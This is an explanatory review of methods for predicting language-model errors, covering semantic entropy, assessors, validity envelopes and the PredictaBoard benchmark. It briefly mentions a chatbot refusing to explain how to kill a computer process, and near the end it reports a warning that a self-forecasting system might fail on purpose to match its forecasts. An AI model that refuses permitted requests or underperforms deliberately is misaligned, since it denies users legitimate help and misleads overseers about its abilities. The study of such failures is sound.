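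Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a range of plausible probabilities for the meanings and narrow it with every answer. They also use the fact that a meaning is at least as probable as all its sampled wordings together. If one sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, its meaning has at least that probability, so a single sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. The procedure stops sampling when the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so it uses fewer samples in clear cases than in doubtful ones. It matched the AUROC of the earlier method with 59% of the samples.

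Small samples also make entropy look too low, because they miss rare meanings. A meaning with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $f_1$ of the meanings appeared exactly once in $n$ answers, the estimated chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is $f_1/n$. In the Canberra example, only Sydney appeared once, so that chance is 10%. The ecologists' formula scales each observed share $\hat p_i$ down to $\tilde p_i = (1 - f_1/n)\,\hat p_i$ and then gives extra weight to meanings that a sample could easily have missed:

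$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\tilde p_i \ln \tilde p_i}{1-(1-\tilde p_i)^n}$$

For Canberra this raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.53. The formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the estimated chance of a new meaning is then 100%. McCabe and colleagues' own version avoids this by also estimating the number of meanings from how similar the answers are.

They compared ten-sample estimates with an estimate from 100 samples that also used token probabilities. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, their correction reduced the plain discrete version's mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73. For Gemma 3 12B on HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting text, the error fell only from 0.09 to 0.06, since there was little to remove. The review *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the version with token probabilities also gives estimates that are too low.

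McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, cite a proof that no entropy estimator is unbiased for all distributions, and they warn that estimators with little bias can vary a lot from sample to sample. Their estimator had the lowest average error in simulations with ten samples and more than ten possible outcomes. The chance of an unseen meaning also matters for prediction, because a model that has given the same answer ten times may still give a different one on the eleventh run.

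### Clustering errors and changes to the model

The accuracy of semantic entropy depends on the test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment test was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure split the answers into two clusters and wrongly indicated uncertainty.

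In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found larger problems when they gave standard entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". The average similarity score was only 0.29 out of 1. An error of this kind could separate the five short Canberra answers from the four full sentences, which would raise the semantic entropy from 0.33 to 0.94 without any change in the answers.

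*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. General-purpose embeddings tend to make the opposite mistake, treating contradictory answers as similar. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a standard embedding model still gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.91. Such a model could easily put the two sotorasib answers in one cluster.

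To fix this, they trained an embedding model for this one task. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the embedding model to treat two right answers to the same question as having the same meaning, and a right and a wrong answer as having different meanings. Across 18 combinations of other models and datasets, some with questions about images, replacing the standard entailment test with the embedding model raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. Comparing the answers also took about a thirtieth of the time. With the standard entailment test, semantic entropy did worse on average than plain token entropy, which scored 0.640 from a single answer. The advantage that the earlier studies reported therefore depends heavily on how well the clustering works for the models and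 answers being tested.

How well the variation between a model's answers indicates errors can also change when the model changes, so a threshold that works for one version may fail for the next. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, trained Qwen2.5 7B further on varied wordings of correct answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.732 to 0.839, although further training without the varied wordings already raised it to 0.803. In Cherif's *HalluScan* (2026), a test of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of the usual relationship.

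Slight changes to a model can shift the probabilities of whole answers, and therefore the semantic entropy computed from them. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) estimate how sensitive each probability is, using mathematics borrowed from quantum physics, and adjust the sensitive ones towards greater uncertainty. They report better AUROC than existing methods across 116 experiments, including some on models compressed by storing the weights less precisely. However, they derive the sensitivity estimates from a mathematical description of the probabilities rather than by altering the model's weights and measuring the effect.

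### How spread limits a predictor

Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3, and makes a fresh random draw on each run. A predictor knows these probabilities but cannot see the draw. If it predicts yes in a share $r$ of cases, it will be right with probability

$$0.7r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.4r$$

This is highest at $r = 1$, so the best strategy is to always predict yes, which is right 70% of the time. Using one run of the model to predict another is the same as setting $r = 0.7$, which gives 0.58, the agreement rate of two independent samples. As in the refund example, this rate is the sum of the squared probabilities, $\sum_i p_i^2$. It cannot exceed the largest $p_i$, so predicting the most likely answer is always at least as accurate as using another run.

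Randomness in a model's answers also limits how well a probability forecast can score. If the model gives one of two answers with probability 0.7, a forecast $q$ for that answer has an expected Brier score of $(q-0.7)^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.21. The expected log score is also lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals the entropy of the model's answer, $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3$, or about 0.61.

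| Probability of the likelier answer | Best guess is right | Two samples agree | Best Brier score | Best log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 58% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The limit over many prompts is the average of the limits for each prompt, so the best possible Brier score is 0 for the model that always solves the same 60 of 100 multiplication problems.

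With more than two possible answers, entropy no longer determines how often the best guess is right. A model that gives one answer with probability 0.86 and four others with 0.035 each has an entropy of 0.60, almost the same as in the 70/30 case, but the best guess is right 86% of the time rather than 70%. The share of the most common meaning is therefore a better measure than entropy for anyone who has to name a single choice.

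Someone who doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them from samples, which makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. In the 70/30 case, someone who sees ten runs and predicts the majority answer (tossing a coin to break a tie) will pick yes about 90% of the time and be right 66% of the time. With more samples, their accuracy approaches 70% but never exceeds it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between an agent's repeated runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, its *outcome consistency* on that task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, and the paper averages this score over tasks. The score is a rescaled agreement rate. Two runs have the same outcome with probability $\hat p^2 + (1-\hat p)^2$, and doubling this probability, then subtracting 1, gives the formula. An agent scores 0.16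 on a task if it succeeds 70% of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

The score is too high when each task is run only a few times. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs per task its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly. Rabanser and colleagues also compare which actions the agent takes and in what order, since two runs can reach the same result in different ways. They measure predictability separately, by checking whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

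### Consistent answers that are surprising or wrong

A model with zero entropy can still surprise people. Suppose a chatbot always gives the same refusal when asked how to kill a process on a computer, because it takes the word "kill" as a sign of violence. A user who has never tried the question might give a refusal a probability of 0.1, and the squared error of that forecast is 0.81. None of this error comes from the model's random draws, and a single trial would remove nearly all of it. Most predictors don't know the model's probabilities, and entropy measures only the error that would remain if they did.

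Consistent answers can also be false. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across all 15 samples. In tests of four models on science and trivia questions, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, which is near or below chance. It can fall below chance because self-consistent errors have almost no semantic entropy by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary a little and are therefore rated more likely to be wrong.

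Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B produced identical text in all ten runs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Such repeated errors are especially common where people share a false belief that the model has learned from its training data. On TruthfulQA, a test built from popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method would not detect such errors.

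### Separating spread from systematic error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency and how much from being wrong in the same way each time. They use a standard result from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Statisticians usually apply the bias-variance decomposition to a model they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the random seed, collecting at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they also vary the worked examples in the prompt. *Error-incoherence* is the variance summed across all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if all of them come from inconsistency.

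The arithmetic is simplest with squared error, one of several versions they ran. Each answer to a multiple-choice question becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between a single answer and the average answer, which equals 1 minus the agreement rate. In these examples the correct option is A.

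| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B 70%, A 30% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The model that always picks B is always wrong and perfectly predictable. The one that picks A 99% of the time has the highest error-incoherence in the table, although its answers are almost as easy to predict. Error-incoherence is a share of the error and does not measure its size. Variance is the better measure for forecasting the model's choices.

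The paper's main version uses the log score and lets the model give a probability $f$ to each option. With $y$ as the correct answer, the average error divides into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of each option's probabilities across runs, rescaled so that the values for all options add up to 1. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on half its runs and 0.2 on the other half. Then $\bar f$ is 0.5 for each option, the bias term is 0.69, the variance term is 0.22, and error-incoherence is 0.24.

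Hägele and colleagues used the measure to compare long and short runs on the same question. They split each model's responses at the median reasoning length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

Bias can only be measured against a correct answer. For coding tasks, the target is to pass all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program. The researchers had no such target for open-ended questions about AI safety, so they report only the variance of the answers' embeddings. This variance may understate disagreement if the embeddings place contradictory answers close together, as the embeddings Hoche and colleagues tested did.

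## The Predictable AI agenda and its definition of unpredictability

The variation in a model's answers limits how well any predictor can do, but most predictors fall short of that limit because they lack information or can't fully use it. A definition of unpredictability therefore has to account for the predictor as well as the target model. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose such a definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in January 2026. They also set out a research agenda, urging developers to stop ranking AI systems mainly by average performance and to build systems whose failures people can anticipate.

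The agenda grew out of work on assessors. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the idea because an average test score says little about how a system will do on one new problem. Their assessor estimates

$$\hat R(r \mid \pi, \mu)$$

which is the probability of result $r$ when a system with profile $\pi$ faces problem $\mu$. The profile can include the system's size or design, so one assessor can learn from the results of many systems. The three researchers proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. A newly released model has few results to learn from, and *100 instances is all you need* (2024) tries to get around this by testing the new model on a small number of items.

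### The definition

In the simple case of one system, one user and one task at a time, the agenda defines unpredictability as

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\big]$$

Here $i$ is the task item, $s$ the system and $u$ the user, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over their combinations, weighted by how often they occur. $V$ is the validity indicator, such as whether the answer is correct, and $v$ is its actual value. $S$ is a strictly proper score for which lower is better, such as the Brier score. $F_b$ is a family of predictors with a limited budget $b$, which might cap their computing power, training data or number of input features. Unpredictability is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in the family can reach.

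With the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, $Q$ has two parts. If $p$ is the true chance of success in each case,

$$Q = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \min_{\hat p \in F_b} \mathbb{E}[(\hat p - p)^2]$$

The first term is the error due to chance. The second is the part of the pattern that no predictor in the family captures, and it shrinks when the predictors become more flexible or receive better information. In practice nobody can try every predictor in a large family, so the best assessor found so far gives only an upper estimate of $Q$.

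### Six cars with the same success rate

The paper illustrates the definition with six self-driving systems, A to F, each of which completes 62.5% of its journeys safely. It describes each journey by how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. A's success depends on the bends, B's on the fog, and C's and D's on both. E and F show no simple pattern.

The paper draws these cars as coloured grids without scores. To put numbers on them, suppose that each feature has four levels and that all sixteen combinations are equally common. The patterns below all give a success rate of 62.5%, and the last four columns show the best Brier score a predictor can reach. (D would resemble C.)

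| Car | Arrives safely | No features | Bends only | Both, logistic formula | Both, any formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always at bend levels 1 and 2, half the time at 3, never at 4 | 0.234 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| B | The same, but for fog | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| C | Whenever the two levels add up to 5 or less | 0.234 | 0.156 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Always if the levels add up to an even number, otherwise a quarter of the time | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.094 |
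| F | 62.5% of the time in every combination | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

A logistic formula adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. It works perfectly for C, which fails once the road and weather together become too difficult. It is useless for E, whose chances go up and down as the levels rise, but a predictor that stores a separate probability for each combination of levels does much better. Neither feature helps predict F, but F could become more predictable if someone discovered that it fails when its tyres are worn and added tyre wear to the inputs.

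An unpredictability figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the predictor family and the features. The paper also acknowledges the risk that researchers could keep changing the inputs or outcomes until something looks predictable. The usual safeguard is pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. Hernández-Orallo has announced an evaluation protocol called PREP-Eval that uses pre-registration.

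### Why the agenda predicts validity

Passengers want to know whether the car will get them there safely, not every turn and braking point, many of which depend on other drivers. The agenda calls driving the car the *base problem* and forecasting whether it will succeed the *alt problem*. It contrasts this approach with Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that models what a system will output, how that output will affect the world, and how good the result will be. An assessor predicts the validity indicator directly from the input, without modelling these intermediate steps.

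Almost any measurable outcome can serve as the indicator, including response time, energy use and fairness. But predicting the indicator instead of the output only helps when many different outputs count as equally good. Someone who needs to know which of two options an agent will choose has to predict the choice itself.

The base and alt problems are easy to confuse, and the journal version of the paper appears to confuse them in one example. It describes a model that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments, and it defines predictability as how often the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the model is right. A model that picks a department at random is right 20% of the time, and the paper gives its predictability as 0.20. By the paper's definition the figure should be 0.80, because always predicting an error would be correct 80% of the time. The paper gives 0.70 for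 a model that always picks the same department and is right 15% of the time, although always predicting an error would be correct 85% of the time. The corrected figures are high only because the models are usually wrong, and a predictor can reach them without knowing anything about a particular complaint.

### The validity envelope

A system that often fails can still be useful if its users know when to rely on it. The agenda calls the conditions under which a system should work its *validity envelope*, and defines it as the largest subset of cases that meets two requirements:

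$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \omega \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[S(\hat p, v)] \le \sigma$$

The operator chooses $\omega$, the lowest acceptable average validity, and $\sigma$, the highest acceptable forecasting loss. With $\omega = 0.9$, car F has no envelope, because it is never more than 62.5% likely to arrive.

Car C exposes a weakness in averaging validity, which is that the envelope can include a combination that always fails. Ten of the sixteen combinations always end safely, so they belong in the envelope. But the largest subset that meets both requirements has eleven combinations, and in one of them the car never arrives. This subset qualifies because its average validity is 10/11, or 0.91, and its forecasting loss is zero, since the failure is perfectly predictable. An operator can avoid this by setting a minimum for each case. The agenda discusses such a *reject rule*, under which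 the system handles only items whose forecast probability of success is above a threshold. This works as long as the forecasts are well calibrated.

To stop a dangerous journey from starting, the envelope has to rely on *anticipative* predictors, which forecast before the system runs. *Reactive* predictors also receive the output $o$, so they estimate $\hat p(V \mid i, o, s, u)$ instead of $\hat p(V \mid i, s, u)$. The extra information can't worsen the best possible score, since a predictor could ignore it, and it often improves that score a lot. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving any multiplication problem on any run. The best forecast before the run is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. After the run, anyone with a calculator can check the answer and score 0. A content filter's good results on finished replies are therefore no evidence that anyone could have predicted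 the same failures from the prompts.

### Two early assessors

In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues tested the approach on the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest whose tasks came mostly from research on animal cognition. They took the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent has to reach a reward in an open 3D arena. They built predictors from 75% of the results and tested them on the rest.

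| Predictor | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecasts success | 0.453 |
| Success rate of all agents together | 0.248 |
| Success rate of the agent in question | 0.176 |
| Decision tree with agent identity and three task features | 0.154 |
| Decision tree with agent identity and all task features | 0.148 |

The three features were the size of the reward, its distance, and whether it was in front of or behind the agent. The full assessor improved on the overall success rate by 0.100. Knowing each agent's own record accounted for 0.072 of that improvement, and details of the task accounted for the remaining 0.028. Comparing the assessor only with the overall success rate would therefore greatly exaggerate what it had learned about the tasks.

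Two of the agents show why the features still matter. Sparklemotion and Juohmaru had similar success rates, but Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's failures followed no clear pattern. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may be the better one to deploy.

The first assessor for language models appeared in the same year as the concept. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built it for data wrangling, which means converting dates, names, phone numbers and similar entries into a standard format. The prompts contained up to ten worked examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, on 194,000 results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. Its inputs were facts about the model, such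 as its size, and yes-or-no features of the text, such as whether an entry starts with a digit. They kept every version of a test item out of the training data, so that the assessor couldn't learn from one model's result on an item before forecasting another model's result on it.

The comparison was with GPT-3's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its answer.

| | Assessor | GPT-3's own confidence |
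|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| Brier score | 0.135 | 0.110 |
| of which calibration | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Needs GPT-3 to run first | No | Yes |

The assessor ranked the items almost as well as GPT-3 did, without running GPT-3. Most of the gap in Brier score came from calibration, which developers can often correct using past results.

Zhou and colleagues then tried a reject rule that skipped every item the assessor gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of answering correctly. The rule rejected 5,340 of the 24,604 test items. GPT-3 had failed 5,114 of these (46% of all its failures) and answered 226 correctly (about 1.6% of all its correct answers, though the paper says 1.5%). Accuracy rose from 55% on all items to 69% on those that remained, and the rule reduced computation by about a fifth.

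By the same numbers, the assessor was overconfident. GPT-3 got 4.2% of the rejected items right, at least four times the rate the assessor had forecast. That error hardly matters when the rule is used to save money on date formats. It would matter more if the rule instead accepted answers that the assessor rated more than 99% likely to be safe. The test was also an easy test of generalisation, because the training and test items came from the same seven types of data.

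### How well people predict a model's errors

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players forecast how well GPT-4 will do on various questions and then learn how well calibrated they were. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the game as evidence that people struggle to predict when language models will be correct. It is weak evidence about people in general, since the players were volunteers rather than a representative sample. Carlini also warns that the questions concern GPT-4 at launch and that newer models probably behave differently.

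Experience with a model doesn't necessarily help people predict its behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues as finding that earlier interactions can bias people's predictions. A model's successes and failures may not follow the pattern people would expect from another person.

In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of how GPT and LLaMA models perform on questions that people find easy or hard. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, people's estimates of difficulty predicted the models' performance well, but people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot and reject wrong answers. People therefore had useful information, which an assessor given their difficulty ratings could have used. Spotting wrong answers is also a reactive task, so people had trouble even with the answer in front of them.

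Dreyfuss and Raux examined advance forecasts more directly, in two controlled online experiments and a field test with a parenting chatbot. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, participants judged the AI as they would judge a person. One mistake on a question they considered easy made them distrust it, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much, although neither revealed much about its real strengths. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Answering "50%" every time would also score 0.25. Participants acted on these beliefs by giving the AI every task or none, when the best choice was to give it some of them.

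These were ordinary users, and specialists with long experience of one model might do better. The result still weakens the case for relying on human oversight alone. Dreyfuss and Raux recommend showing users explicit confidence signals or an external assessor's forecasts, and they warn that a humanlike interface may make people's errors worse.

### Should predictability come before performance?

The agenda's modest claim is that, of two otherwise equal systems, the more predictable one is better. Few people would disagree, since users can ignore a forecast they don't need. The agenda's bolder claim is that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The paper gives mostly practical reasons for this. A human driver can take over in time only if someone can tell which conditions are dangerous, and courts consider whether harm was foreseeable when they assign liability.

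One objection is that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The paper accepts this and says developers should look for the best combinations of validity and predictability, which softens its bold claim. How much performance a user should give up for predictability then depends on how serious a mistake would be.

A car that completes 99.9% of its journeys safely and crashes at random on the rest can be worse than one that is safe on only 62.5% of journeys, if an assessor predicts the second car's failures perfectly and users decline those journeys. If a safe journey is worth 1, a declined journey 0, and a crash $-c$, the first car is worth $0.999 - 0.001c$ per journey and the second 0.625, so the second is better when $c$ is above 374. A serious crash is surely worse than 374 cancelled trips, and someone who made two journeys a day in the first car could expect a crash about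 every 500 days. For a program that suggests film titles, a bad suggestion does almost no harm, and the 99.9% system is clearly better. The claim that the more predictable system is better is therefore right for some uses and wrong for others. It also requires that users can decline a task, which a patient in an emergency may not be able to do.

Another objection is that developers needn't choose, because better models will also be more predictable. In the GPT-3 experiment, the largest model failed less often than the smallest, but its failures were no easier to identify. The average success rate rose from 52% to 69%, and the assessor's Brier score improved from 0.144 to 0.125. The higher success rate alone would improve a constant forecast's score from about 0.249 to 0.214. The assessor removed about 42% of the constant forecast's error for both models.

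An assessor is itself a trained model and can fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is a harder problem for the agenda. Average performance has the same weakness, so this is not a reason to favour performance over predictability. But a user who sees a confident forecast may take risks that they would not have taken on the basis of an average score. The car example leaves out this danger because it assumes a perfect assessor. If the assessor wrongly approved one dangerous journey for every thousand safe ones, the second car would crash about as often per completed journey as the first, and would also refuse more than a third of its passengers.

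Training for predictability could also make a system perform worse. The paper warns that a system responsible for forecasting its own success has conflicting goals, so it may sacrifice performance to make its forecasts more accurate. In the extreme case, it could forecast failure and then fail on purpose. A separate assessor removes the conflict only if developers don't reward the target model for matching the assessor's forecasts.

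## PredictaBoard: separating predictability from accuracy

A language model that always succeeds or always fails is perfectly predictable. Even a forecast that gives every case the model's average success rate gets a better Brier score the further that rate is from 50%. A raw predictability score therefore mixes how often the model succeeds with how well a forecaster can tell which cases it will get wrong.

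PredictaBoard, a benchmark that Pacchiardi and colleagues released in 2025, scores pairs of a target model and an assessor. Its main measure is the share of questions a pair can handle at an error rate the user is willing to accept. Pacchiardi and colleagues motivate this measure by comparing two systems, one with an accuracy of 0.66 and a Brier score of 0.132, and the other with a lower accuracy of 0.50 but a better Brier score of 0.029.

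Those figures don't determine how the failures are distributed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's chance of answering each question correctly is 0%, 50% or 100%, and that the assessor knows which. Only the 50% questions add to the Brier score, at 0.25 each, so we can calculate the share of questions in each group.

| | Sure successes | Coin tosses | Sure failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% system | 39.6% | 52.8% | 7.6% |
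| 50% system | 44.2% | 11.6% | 44.2% |

For a user without the assessor, the 66% system is the better choice. For a user who can't accept any mistakes, the 50% system is better, because it can safely answer 44.2% of the questions, compared with 39.6% for the 66% system. If one error in ten is acceptable, both systems can also answer some of the coin-toss questions, and the 50% system still leads, with 55% of questions to the other's 50%. At one error in five, the 66% system leads, with 66% of questions to the other's 62.5%. Which system is more usable therefore depends on the error rate the user can accept, which neither accuracy nor the Brier score takes into account.

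### Building an accuracy-rejection curve

Take ten questions and sort them by the assessor's forecast, highest first. The target model, P, gets seven of them right.

| Questions kept | Forecast for the last one kept | P's answer to it | Accuracy on all those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | right | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | right | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | right | 1.00 |
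| 6 | 0.74 | wrong | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.66 | right | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.51 | right | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.35 | wrong | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 0.70 |

The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots the last column against the share of questions rejected. With no rejections, accuracy is 0.70. Rejecting the question with the lowest forecast raises it to 0.78, rejecting the lowest two raises it to 0.88, and rejecting the lowest five raises it to 1.

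The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of questions the pair can keep while accuracy stays at or above a chosen level. At a 10% error tolerance, which requires an accuracy of 0.9, Model P can keep five questions, so its region is 0.5. At a 20% tolerance it can keep eight, so its region is 0.8. Accuracy does not always fall as the pair keeps more questions. At a 15% tolerance the region is also 0.8, although keeping only six questions would exceed the tolerance.

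The *area under the accuracy-rejection curve* summarises the results across all tolerances. With ten questions, it is roughly the average of the last column, 0.90. A useless assessor would give an area of 0.70 on average, because accuracy would not be expected to change however many questions it rejected. A perfect ranking would give 0.94.

Suppose a second model, Q, gets eight of the ten questions right, and its assessor ranks the two wrong answers third and eighth, which gives the assessor an AUROC of 0.5. At a 10% tolerance, Q can keep only two questions, compared with P's five. At a 20% tolerance, Q can keep all ten, compared with P's eight, because its accuracy is 0.8 and it meets the tolerance without an assessor.

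The curve uses only the order of the forecasts, so like AUROC it doesn't measure calibration. An operator has to choose the cut-off from past results, without the outcomes that were used to choose it in the table. A small sample is a poor guide, because even if P had only a 0.8 chance of getting each of its top five questions right, it would get all five right 33% of the time.

### Results for 41 models

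Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models. They combined four methods of turning a question's text into a list of numbers with three kinds of classifier, which gave twelve assessors for each model and 492 model-assessor pairs in all. They trained the assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and tested them on another part. They also tested them out of distribution on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

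Most of the assessors ranked questions little better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. At a 20% error tolerance, the top pairs had large valid regions. At 10% and 5%, the regions shrank sharply, and the ranking of the pairs changed with the tolerance. On BIG-Bench Hard, the regions were smaller, and different pairs ranked highest, according to the PredictaBoard project page. The best pair on MMLU-Pro may therefore not be the best for a new kind of question.

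A short calculation shows why the shrinkage is so steep. Assume that the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the stated AUROC. The valid region is then:

| Model's accuracy | Assessor's AUROC | 20% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 85% | 66% | 49% |
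| 85% | 0.7 | 100% | 71% | 20% |

An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 gives high scores to many wrong answers. An operator who needs 95% accuracy has to set the cut-off so high that almost nothing passes. A better assessor and a more accurate model both help, but a better assessor helps more when the operator can tolerate few errors.

The third row also shows that the valid region does not separate predictability from accuracy, because it grows when the model improves even if the assessor ranks no better. According to the project page, the best pairs always included models with high average accuracy, as one would expect. The area under the curve has the same limitation. A model that is right 90% of the time scores about 0.90 with a useless assessor, the same as P. Both measures suit someone choosing a system, but neither can show a researcher whether a model's failures have become easier to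 predict.

### Adjusting for the base rate

The most direct correction is to compare an assessor with a constant forecast of the model's success rate, as Winkler's score and the simpler skill score do. By the skill score, the assessor's error is 41% lower than the constant forecast's for the 66% system and 88% lower for the 50% system.

A 2026 contest shows how much the correction can matter. In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, entrants write programs that forecast whether an AI system will succeed on questions from an unfamiliar benchmark, without running the system. The organisers, a Stanford research group, reveal 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and then 31 real outcomes for each pairing of a system and a benchmark. They compute a Brier score at each stage and take a weighted average of the six, giving the first and last half weight. A program that always forecasts 0.5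 scores 0.25.

One entry ignores the questions altogether. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, forecast the same probability for every question in a pairing:

$$\hat p = \frac{2m + s}{2 + n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outcomes revealed so far, $s$ is the number of successes among them, and $m$ is a starting estimate taken from public test results. With $m = 0.5$ and five successes in seven, the forecast is 6/9, or 0.67. The entry scored 0.188 in its official run, a quarter below the score from always forecasting 0.5.

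Nearly all of that gain came from learning the new pairing's success rate. On 79 public pairings, the Brier score fell from 0.253 with no outcomes revealed to 0.174 with 31 revealed. Starting every system at 0.5 barely changed the average (0.1996 instead of 0.2003), so the systems' earlier records did not improve the predictions. Within a pairing, the entry has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, and its skill score would be about zero if computed for each pairing separately. The contest's score is reasonable for its purpose of saving testing costs by estimating results from a few trials, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone can foresee individual failures.

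Even after adjustment for the base rate, a skill score still depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving each of 100 problems, so that no assessor's expected skill score can be above 0. A researcher then adds 100 problems that the model always solves and 100 that it never solves. An assessor that can tell the three groups apart has a skill score of 0.68 and an AUROC of 0.95, although the original 100 problems are as unpredictable as before. A benchmark that covers a wide range of difficulty will make almost any model look predictable.

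### Matching models and plotting both measures

Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing models that have the same accuracy on the same questions. Rabanser and colleagues use this comparison to answer the objection that a capable enough agent will automatically be reliable. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent and calibrated. But below 100%, one agent may fail on the same identifiable tasks every time, while another with equal accuracy fails on different tasks in each run. Developers can debug the first agent or avoid giving it those tasks.

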